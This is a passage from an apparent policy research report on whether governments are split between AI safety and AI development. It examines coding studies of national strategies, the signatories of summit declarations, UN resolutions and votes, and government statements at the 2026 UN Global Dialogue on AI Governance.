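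However, they added mostly technical policies. Adams and colleagues describe policies on reliability, resilience and protection against misuse, and complain that these neglect harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Such a policy might require a hospital to test a diagnostic tool without addressing catastrophic risk. The index is therefore evidence of wide agreement on ordinary product safety, but not on frontier AI.

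### Studies that find convergence

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from national strategies. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 of them for whether they included particular goals, methods and principles. Support for research appeared in 71, ethical use of AI in 68 and capacity building in 61. Only 23 had human rights as a goal, and fewer than 35 listed respect for human dignity as a principle.

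In this study, "building capacity" means building a country's own capacity. Jamaica's strategy qualifies because it promises citizens digital skills, and Canada's because it aims to raise productivity through research. Neither has to help another country to qualify, and much of this agreement is therefore about growth. The study also codes only whether a theme is present, so a passing phrase counts the same as a funded programme.

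The study covers frontier safety even less. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future researchers add AI safety frameworks and sovereign data infrastructure to the codebook, because newer strategies emphasise them more. So their results leave out much of what governments are supposed to disagree about. The results also mostly describe policy before ChatGPT had any effect on it, since 51 of the 74 strategies date from 2022 or earlier.

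The difference between mentioning a topic and emphasizing it may also explain why two findings on Africa appear to conflict. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies closely match the AU's on ethical use and data protection, while Iluobe and Selvan found that attention to safety varies widely. Both can be right if most governments mention ethics but only some discuss it at length.

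*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen texts from international and European bodies, dated 2018 to 2025. The researchers coded six by hand and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. They then ran a topic model on all thirteen and found 26 topics that EU and non-EU texts shared. Sustainable development, computing resources and global cooperation were among the most common topics in the non-EU texts, while the later EU texts concentrated on risk and compliance.

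Golpayegani and colleagues warn that issuers often use the "same terminology" for "different values", so words such as "trustworthy" can conceal disagreement. Jobin and colleagues found the same problem in ethics guidelines in 2019. EU bodies issued eight of the thirteen texts, and none came from China, BRICS or the AU, so the study cannot show whether the overlap extends to the governments most often placed in the opposite camp.

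Turobov and two co-authors covered more of those governments, because their documents came from APEC, ASEAN, the AU and the G20. A language model did the first coding, and people then checked the quotations and developed the themes. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes, which included skills, work, gender equality, climate policy and international cooperation, but not safety.

Broad themes make agreement easy to find. On gender equality, for example, APEC asked whether policy served women at all, the AU wanted less biased systems, and the G20 wanted more women to study technology. The authors regard these as different routes to the same end, but they could equally be different policies under one heading. The absence of a safety theme is also hard to interpret, because the collection starts in 2015, long before frontier AI became a diplomatic subject.

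*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025), a separate article on the 71 G20 documents, reports that their passages on AI governance never use language of competition, race or rivalry. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis of geopolitical rivalry, because G20 texts need the agreement of both the US and China, and neither is likely to sign a document that describes it as a rival. The article and the larger report also come from one project, which aims to challenge the idea of an AI arms race, so they are not independent findings.

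Studies that record only whether a text mentions a topic could miss disagreements about it. Data Privacy Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* compares the 2025 BRICS statement with a declaration by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Both groups want minimum global standards for AI, and both discuss disinformation. But BRICS wants public institutions to monitor and correct misleading content, while the coalition emphasises freedom of expression.

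### Where the studies agree

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ethical language is almost universal. Issuers from the Global South and China give development more weight than Western-led bodies do, whichever way one adjusts the scores of Guey and colleagues. Safety in a broad sense appears in texts from every region, though unevenly. No study reports a government dismissing safety as a distraction.

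This evidence favours a shared list with different emphases over two opposed camps, but only moderately. The studies that find a shared list mostly cover national strategies or groups with mixed membership, and the one that finds two groups used a formula that was almost bound to produce them. Most of the studies also don't separate severe risk from everyday harm, the distinction on which the declarations differ most.

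### What a fairer design would measure

A fairer study would compare only joint declarations since 2023, including the growth-oriented texts from Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi. It would score severe risk, everyday harm, rights, development, growth and sovereignty separately, without subtracting one score from another.

The grades should measure commitment rather than length, since a longer passage on one subject automatically reduces the share of the text left for the others. A simple scale might be:

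- 0: the text does not mention the subject.
- 1: the signatories approve of action on it.
- 2: they undertake to act themselves.
- 3: they name a sum, a deadline or a body responsible.

On this scale, Bletchley's "resolve" on frontier risk would score at least 2, and its "welcome" on development would score 1. Coders would need further rules for some cases. For example, the Kigali declaration gives an amount for its fund but doesn't say who will pay it, so coders would have to decide in advance whether to score that as a 3.

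If researchers graded each text separately for safety and development, they could test whether the two goals compete. The grades should have a strong negative correlation if the texts come from two opposed camps, and a weak or positive one if they draw on a shared list of topics. To test for geopolitical rivalry, researchers would also record each text's sponsor and date, and check whether rival sponsors write similar clauses.

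Two people should grade every text independently, with the issuer's name removed where possible, so that their expectations of Chinese or American texts don't bias the grades. Someone who reads Chinese should grade the Chinese originals, because *anquan* is ambiguous. The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has useful precedents. Each record is marked to show whether a person or an AI system extracted it, doubtful AI-assisted records go to two researchers, and translated material gets a separate check.

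Software could help with synonyms. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines word frequencies and topic modelling with a method that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. This method can match passages that express the same idea in different words, such as "AI safety" and some uses of "secure AI", and separate passages that share a word but differ in content. People would still have to judge how firm a promise is.

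The small number of declarations would limit even this design. With about eighteen texts, a correlation would need to be above roughly 0.47 or below roughly -0.47 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the same governments sign several of the texts and their drafters copy from one another.

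## Who signed, sponsored and refused

Governments often endorse texts that they did little to write, so the lists of endorsers are separate evidence from the wording. Many states endorsed both safety-focused and development-focused texts, which would be unlikely if there were two opposed camps. But the first sponsors of two rival UN resolutions in 2024 were more clearly divided.

### How many governments endorsed each text

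Published totals differ, mostly because people counted at different dates, counted different documents, or included organisations as well as states.

- Bletchley, 2023: 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, give 27 countries in attendance, possibly because they left out the host.
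- Seoul, 2024: ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement a day later. The Australian government lists both groups.
- Paris, 2025: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, in the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada.
- New Delhi, 2026: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, in the current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

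The number of Paris signatories causes the most confusion. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, and Natorski writes of more than 60 countries. The list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 lines, but 15 of them are for organisations and companies, such as the OECD and Hugging Face. It also names Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so the country total is still 58. HRD's figure may be those 58 countries plus the six intergovernmental bodies on the list.

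The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi declaration grew. On 21 February, two days after the date on the declaration, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). One more country has joined since.

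The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code, but other governments can support it through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. The group began with more than 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Membership is voluntary and requires little of governments, since the code is addressed to companies. Only 34 members took part in that month's meeting in Tokyo.

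The number of signatory countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. Later hosts invited more governments, and the New Delhi text committed signatories to less, so the increase does not show that agreement on AI tripled.

### States that endorsed both kinds of text

The table compares thirteen states. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because the leaders' declaration was open to so few states. A dash in the last column means only that neither Natorski nor the Japanese ministry names the state as a member.

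| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | BRICS 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Hiroshima Friends Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Not a member | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Not a member | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a member | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
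| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer in 2026 |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a member | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a member | No | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a member | Yes | – |

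India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) supported the G7's code for developers, the Seoul ministers' passages on weapons and loss of control, and the BRICS statement on access and sovereignty.

BRICS had ten confirmed members when its leaders adopted that statement. Five of them (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Russia and South Africa had not. Saudi Arabia had also endorsed the declaration and would bring the count to six of eleven, but it had not formally confirmed its BRICS membership after being invited. Indonesia and the UAE joined BRICS after the Bletchley summit, and neither withdrew from the declaration.

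The Paris statement is partly a development text, and the overlap is larger if it is counted as one. Of the 28 countries that originally endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 endorsed the Paris statement, and 21 of those 22 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

Poorer countries usually signed texts about frontier AI when they had the chance, and the Seoul lists are the clearest evidence of this. The ten countries behind the leaders' declaration were all rich, but a day later India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the ministers' statement, which describes severe risks in more detail than any other summit text.

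Most African states never had the chance to sign the summit declarations. Three endorsed Bletchley, seven endorsed Paris and twelve endorsed New Delhi, compared with the 52 listed as signatories in Kigali. The high overlap in signatories therefore applies to the countries that the hosts invited, which tended to be large, rich or active in technology diplomacy. Whether Malawi or Chad would have endorsed the Bletchley text is unknown.

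### China at Seoul, the US and the UK in Paris

A government that did not sign a declaration did not necessarily refuse to, because it may have stayed away from the summit or not been invited. In two cases, however, governments took part in a summit but did not sign its declaration.

China was involved in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministerial statement, The Independent reported. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main participants in the ministers' session. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) writes that Chinese representatives did sign a ministerial statement, but the official text names all 27 signatory countries and China is not one of them.

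None of these accounts gives China's reason for not joining the ministers' statement. The Foundation notes that no Chinese official attended the leaders' session, and that the organisers of the previous summit had aimed part of it at "like-minded countries", meaning democracies. China may have resented being invited only to the second day. It may also have disliked the ministers' detailed plans for frontier models, which went well beyond what it had accepted at Bletchley. Its reason can't be inferred from the list of countries, because Brazil and Ireland also endorsed Bletchley and are missing from the ministers' statement, and nobody takes Ireland's absence as a rejection of AI safety.

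The US and the UK did not sign the statement at the Paris summit. Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its decision. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", and that it was joining other initiatives at the summit. According to HRD, the UK government also thought the statement lacked practical content on global governance.

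Natorski gives a different explanation, that the US and the UK refused because the text mentioned "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This is plausible for the US, whose new administration disliked both words, but British officials said they objected because the text did too little. If they meant it, the two governments had nearly opposite reasons for refusing, so their refusals do not make them a bloc on AI.

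Neither China's refusal in Seoul nor the UK and US refusal in Paris is good evidence of a split between safety and development. China did not sign the Seoul text on severe risk but signed the broader Paris text nine months later. That fits such a split, but China had also signed the declaration at Bletchley, the summit that put safety first. The UK hosted that summit, yet it did not object to the Paris passages on helping developing countries. China, the UK and the US all later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Russia, Iran and Israel.

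### Two UN resolutions in 2024

In 2024 the US and China each introduced an AI resolution in the UN General Assembly. The US resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, passed on 21 March. The Chinese resolution, on international cooperation in capacity building, passed on 1 July.

The American resolution covers both safety and development, although the titles suggest one resolution on each. According to Natorski, it presents AI as a way to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, warns that "improper or malicious" design and use could create risks, and calls for help with capacity building. The Chinese resolution is narrower. It calls on states to include capacity building in their national policies and to cooperate more closely on it.

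The US and Chinese resolutions differ more on who should act. The US resolution invites companies, researchers and civil society to contribute to regulation and governance, and urges the private sector to obey domestic and international law. In the Chinese resolution, states lead, and everyone else mainly supplies money, technical help and partnerships. This difference reflects an old dispute about how much say groups outside government should have in digital policy. Several civil society groups thought even the US resolution did not reflect a true multi-stakeholder model, as they wrote in a joint statement in April, after its adoption. The lawyer Annika Knauer pointed to another weakness, that states could opt out by citing their own national strategies.

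The first co-sponsors of each draft are the clearest sign of a split. A co-sponsor formally supports a draft resolution before the Assembly adopts it. Early co-sponsors usually know the sponsor well or helped with the text, while others add their names once the draft is clearly going to pass. According to Natorski, the first co-sponsors of the US draft were European and other developed countries, with a few countries from Africa and Asia, while the first co-sponsors of the Chinese draft were developing countries from Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

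Many other countries from around the world had joined both lists of sponsors by the time the Assembly adopted the resolutions. It adopted both without a vote, which means only that no state asked for one. The adoption therefore left no record of which governments were keen, which were indifferent and which were unhappy but unwilling to object publicly.

A Group of Friends, an informal club of UN members that promotes a subject between meetings, then formed around each resolution. The US and Morocco lead one with around 70 countries. China and Zambia lead the other, on capacity building, with around 80, though Natorski elsewhere says representatives of about 100 states took part. Natorski concludes that the sponsors and groups tend to split between the Global North and the Global South, along the lines of the UN's traditional regional groups.

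The evidence supports only a tendency. Natorski does not list the members of either group or measure how far they overlap, and the overlap cannot be worked out from the totals, since 70 and 100 add up to fewer than the UN's 193 members. But the American group cannot consist only of rich countries. The OECD has 38 members, so even if all of them had joined, about 30 more must have come from outside it. Morocco's role as co-leader suggests that ties to Washington or Beijing matter as well as income.

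The sponsorship lists would therefore support the rivalry hypothesis about as well as the two-camps one. But no state forced a vote on its rival's draft, which counts against a strong version of either hypothesis. A government that thought capacity building was a distraction, or that safety was a pretext for holding poor countries back, could have forced a vote with few consequences for itself.

### The Global Digital Compact and the scientific panel

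In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the Pact for the Future. In it, governments promised to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. They also wanted AI governance to have "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", and meaningful participation by other stakeholders.

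The drafters consulted companies, experts and other non-state groups in eight thematic sessions, but only governments negotiated the text, and they were still amending it on the day of adoption. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had insisted that states lead the process. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria were reluctant, and a last-minute attempt to stop the adoption failed. Since the pact also covers many subjects other than AI, their reluctance is weak evidence of how they regard AI safety or capacity building.

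Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 put the promise into effect by setting the terms for the dialogue and for a panel of 40 experts, who are to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, but in speeches afterwards the two sides valued different things in it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed sovereignty, equity and capacity building. He also warned other delegations not to mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on its core priorities. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, praised the panel's scientific independence and the role of non-state participants, and added that the panel and the dialogue would both help developing countries build capacity.

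At the same meeting, the US called for a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution, but it soon became clear that this did not mean the US supported it.

### When the Assembly did vote

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on appointing the panel's 40 members, and this time the US asked for a recorded vote. The table shows the result alongside the other recorded votes on AI that Natorski lists, which were all about military uses.

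| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| 24 December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 5 |
| 12 February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117 | 2: Paraguay, United States | 2: Tunisia, Ukraine |

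Citing sovereignty, the American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She asked the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to a Russian-nominated expert who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account does not explain the positions of Paraguay or Tunisia.

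The US voted differently from almost every other country that took part. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. Another 72 member states recorded no vote, for reasons that could range from caution to absence.

The US had also taken up the sovereignty argument that Russia and Iran used at UNESCO in 2021 to resist international language on AI. It now used that argument against a UN panel that both of those governments accepted. Iran's delegate instead asked that developing countries be heard and benefit from impartial scientific advice. China wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", while the British delegate asked it to publish its working methods so that governments could trust its reports. None of these three delegates asked the panel to drop another's priority.

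The military votes also did not follow the usual groupings of countries. In the December 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, as did China, India and Iran. Security concerns probably explain these abstentions better than income does, since several of the governments had a war nearby or an arms programme to protect.

India endorsed every text in the earlier comparison of thirteen states, but it voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and abstained on the 2024 one. The UAE, the only other state in the comparison that endorsed every text and had joined BRICS before 2025, abstained in 2023. The summit declarations did not require either government to take a position on autonomous weapons. According to a note in Digital Watch's version of the Paris statement, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, as previous summits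 had.

### What a double signature is worth

Overlapping signatures could reflect real agreement or promises that require nothing of the signatories. The lists look the same in either case, so telling which is true requires other evidence.

Much evidence supports the view that signing a declaration means little. The declarations create no legal duties, and endorsers do not have to report on what they did next. Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the US all endorsed the New Delhi text, which repeatedly uses the words "voluntary" and "non-binding". The US had voted against the UN panel a week earlier. A signature on a text that all these governments can accept reveals very little about any of them. The co-sponsor lists for the two 2024 resolutions also support this view, because only the early co-sponsors were divided.

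But governments do not treat signing as entirely trivial. The US and the UK accepted unflattering headlines in Paris rather than sign. EU governments put the Paris statement through formal approval. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations voted to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, after the deadline had been extended twice. The extensions suggest that officials were reading the text.

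The refusals are worth more attention than the signatures, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of the governments that agree with a text sign it, and that 85% of those that disagree sign it anyway to avoid a fuss. A signature then raises the odds that a government agrees by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.95 ÷ 0.85), while a refusal raises the odds that it disagrees by a factor of three (0.15 ÷ 0.05). Other numbers would give different factors, but as long as nearly every government signs, a refusal is fairly strong evidence of a government's view and a signature is only weak evidence.

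Refusals are rare, and those on record do not divide rich countries from poor ones, or supporters of safety from supporters of development. A government's signature on both a safety text and a development text shows at most that it found both acceptable. That still counts against the two-camps hypothesis, which predicted that each side would object to the other's main concern. It is much weaker evidence that governments share a list of priorities, because a government can accept a clause on biological weapons or on computing power for Africa without wanting one.

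Early sponsorship is a better guide to what governments want, since it takes diplomats' time and ties a country's name to a draft that might fail. By that measure there is a North-South tendency, at least for the two resolutions of 2024. But the United States and China were each gathering support for their own text at the time, so their allies would have had reason to sponsor early whatever the subject.

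## What governments say when consulted: the UN Global Dialogue of 2026

A joint declaration records only what all its signatories could accept. In 2026 the UN asked governments for their individual views twice, first in a written consultation and then at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultation, governments put capacity building ahead of safety. In Geneva, most speakers asked for or offered wider access to AI, and few mentioned severe risk. The UK, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, did not mention it.

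### The written consultation

The UN invited governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society groups to send in their views. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held separate talks with governments, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

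Governments can add both subjects to a declaration at no cost, but the consultation form made them choose. The copy that the OECD (2026) filled in lets respondents select at most four of seven themes from the General Assembly resolution that set up the dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- AI capacity building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
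- interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Respondents ticked themes on this form but did not rank them. A group's top theme was presumably the one that the most members ticked, so the margin matters. If 80 of 100 governments ticked capacity building and 78 ticked safety, capacity building would come first even though at least 58 governments had ticked both.

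The themes also overlap. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI could tick either safety or human oversight, and so could someone who worries about biased hiring software. The ranking therefore cannot distinguish concern about severe risks from concern about everyday harms.

Respondents were asked for priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so the question was also partly about what they could do. A government can train civil servants or build a data centre. An advocacy group usually can't, but it can campaign for safety rules. Some of the difference between the groups' answers may therefore reflect their roles rather than their concerns.

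The result also does not show a North-South divide, because it treats all governments as one group. Suppose 60 developing countries and 30 rich ones made submissions, and 65 governments ticked capacity building while 58 ticked safety. The 65 could be 55 developing countries and 10 rich ones, which would be a deep divide, or 43 and 22, which would mean that rich and poor countries chose capacity building at almost the same rate. Only a regional breakdown could distinguish these cases.

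### What governments said in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 50 of them spoke in the two plenary sessions for governments. Most had three minutes before the organisers switched off the microphone. Time ran out before everyone on the list had spoken, and Brazil was not among the speakers. The table is based on the United Nations' automatic transcripts of the two days, *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

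| Speaker | On risk and safety | On access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary cooperation with industry on "AI security"; no specific severe danger | Spreading American AI to partner countries |
| China | "Unforeseen" risks; a balance between development and safety | Equal rights, open models, help with capacity building |
| India | Human oversight and preventing misuse | Capacity gaps must close before the Global South can take a meaningful part |
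| European Union | Frontier AI is advancing within weeks; criminals could damage power grids | "Widely accessible" AI, with most detail on Europe's own computing power |
| United Kingdom | A shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks | AI tools in over 40 African languages; support for 13 AI labs |
| Indonesia | Human oversight, data protection, child safety | Computing power, local-language AI, voluntary finance |
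| Kenya | A common baseline for safety | Affordable computing power, representative data, fair financing |
| Malawi | Poor countries may have to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind" | Energy, computing power and skills |
| Spain | Growing cyber, biological, democratic and security risks | Less inequality between North and South |
| Georgia | Preventing "existential risks"; aligning AI with human values | Warning against concentrated power |

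The American and Chinese speakers both offered access to AI through their own industries. The US wanted to spread "the full AI stack", from chips to applications. China's minister said that Chinese open models had made AI cheaper to adopt. In another session, China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). Thailand's minister offered his country as common ground between competing powers.

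These speeches fit the rivalry hypothesis better than the idea of a contest between safety and development. Brookings drew a similar conclusion in its comparison of that summer's meetings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group on capacity building that China and Zambia lead, repeated in milder terms the complaints about sanctions and supply chains in China's 2023 initiative, which China's own minister had left out of his statement. She urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law. She also repeated the initiative's demands that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and that suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve. But the group also wanted countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data, so it did not treat safety as a concern only for rich countries.

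### Capacity before compliance

Indonesia's minister came closest to ranking development above safety. She said governance must go beyond managing risk, and ended with the principle "capacity before compliance". This could mean that poor countries should not have to follow safety rules until they are richer, or that whoever writes the rules should first help others meet them.

The second reading fits the rest of her speech better. She treated human rights and meaningful human oversight as central to AI governance. She also described an Indonesian regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk digital platforms. Platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts under it in five months. Indonesia had also signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks in 2024. Its government evidently accepts binding rules for companies, and probably objects to rules that other countries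 set for Indonesia.

Speaking for a country with very little AI, Malawi's minister said it lacks reliable energy, connectivity and scale, yet "we are expected to meet the same high standards". He asked for investment rather than lower standards. Chad's minister said that ethics was no barrier to development and wanted international cooperation to take account of each country's means. Neither government had signed any of the summit declarations, so their speeches are some of the best evidence of how the uninvited countries see safety and development.

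The Group of 77 (G77) and China took a similar position. Their *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses almost the same words on behalf of the Global South. The G77 statement covers safe and trustworthy AI in a single paragraph near the end, which calls transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential" and adds that countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice. The statement clearly frames AI around development, but it treats safety as something that needs funding and does not resist it.

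### Who mentioned severe risk

Georgia's president was the only government speaker to use the term "existential risks", and Spain's minister was the only one to name biological risks. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. Eswatini's prime minister came about as close as any speaker to describing loss of control, saying that AI systems must not determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority".

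Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, had just warned governments that no known technical method guarantees that AI will follow human instructions. He also spoke about unequal access to AI. The G77 welcomed the panel's report as confirmation that computing power and expertise are too concentrated. Spain's minister also welcomed it, but turned immediately to the growing risks.

The speakers agreed much more about everyday harm. The US, the EU, France, Indonesia, Iraq, Pakistan and Eswatini all wanted to protect children, although they did not all want the same rules.

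Governments disagreed more about whether rules should be binding, and they did not split by wealth. The US representative called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach agile enough for AI security. The prime minister of Luxembourg, one of the richest countries in Europe, wanted binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. The prime minister of Eswatini, a much poorer country, took a similar position, saying that voluntary principles "are not enough". Bahrain said it was leading early work towards a study of a possible global treaty on AI risks.

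### Does human rights language divide governments?

*Dialogue as Governance*, an October 2026 analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared the written statements. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of the G77, the group on capacity building, Japan or Türkiye, but the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The analysis concludes that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

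The examples do not suggest a division between rich and poor countries. Japan is a member of the G7. Uruguay delivered the G77 statement, which omits human rights, but included them in its own statement. Lesotho endorsed the G77 statement and also asked for meaningful human oversight wherever AI affects fundamental rights. India, Indonesia, Mozambique, Somalia, Botswana and Guatemala all mentioned human rights in their speeches, while the American, Chinese and British speakers did not.

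The G77 was more likely silent because a large bloc needs wording that all its members accept, and some of them dislike human rights language. The G77 did ask for "respect for international law", which includes human rights treaties, but a government can endorse that phrase without drawing attention to its own human rights record.

Some governments focused mainly on rights. Switzerland spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The coalition warned of arbitrary surveillance and of misinformation that weakens democratic institutions. Both are dangers of AI that come from people who control it, including governments.

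### How the setting influenced the answers

The UN called the sessions for governments "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". That title and a three-minute speaking limit gave ministers good reason to talk about access and leave out biological weapons. The British speech is the clearest example. The UK had started the summit series on frontier safety, but the only projects its minister described were for development, including a maternal health service in Kenya. Someone who knew British policy only from this speech might think the UK puts development first.

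Poorer countries also had a financial reason to stress what they lacked. The UN secretary-general was about to propose a global fund for AI, and potential donors were in the room. Zimbabwe's minister supported the fund, and Pakistan's called for progress on it. Their needs are real, but a government asking for money will naturally say more about those needs than about its fears of frontier models.

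Participation was uneven too. Another *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered at preparatory talks in New York in April, asked the organisers for travel support for developing countries. Written submissions are cheaper than travel, but they still require staff who follow AI policy and know about the consultation. Among non-government groups, those already worried about AI were probably the most likely to respond, which may have moved safety up their rankings.

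However, speakers from outside government talked about the AI divide as well as safety. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, began with the gap in AI use. Microsoft estimates that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, described the AI divide and the governance of risk as one agenda.

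### What the co-chairs thought governments agreed on

After the meeting, the co-chairs published a summary with four "areas of emerging convergence". According to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they are:

- AI's promise for development and innovation, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access
- the need for investment and cooperation to close divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
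- human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system
- international cooperation that includes companies and civil society, with the UN as a place to convene it

The abstract does not mention frontier AI or severe risk. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had opened the meeting by naming four priorities, the first of which was safety, including common baselines for frontier systems.

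Governments did not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out. No government had to accept the item on human rights, so its inclusion does not disprove the claim that governments are divided over rights. Governments also could not strike out a passage on severe risk, so the topic's absence from the four areas probably reflects how little the speakers said about it, rather than an objection from one of them.

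EJIL: Talk! also identifies universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern that access, as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. But governments do not yet mean the same thing by access. The US offered American products, China offered open models, and the G77 wanted the capacity to develop and adapt the technology itself. A country could get both the American products and the open models and still depend on foreign companies for every improvement.

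## What governments built and funded afterwards

Signing a declaration takes almost no money or staff, but a testing institute, an international organisation or a fund needs both. Since 2023 governments have mostly built separate bodies for safety and for development. Several governments, including the UK, Canada and Kenya, take part in both, which suggests that governments have not split into two camps that each fund only their own priority. Most of the money promised to poorer countries still has no named donor.

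### Testing, scientific review and company reports

The UK put an initial £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and develops better tests. The US, Canada, Japan and Singapore set up similar bodies. In November 2024 the UK and these four countries launched an international network with Australia, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

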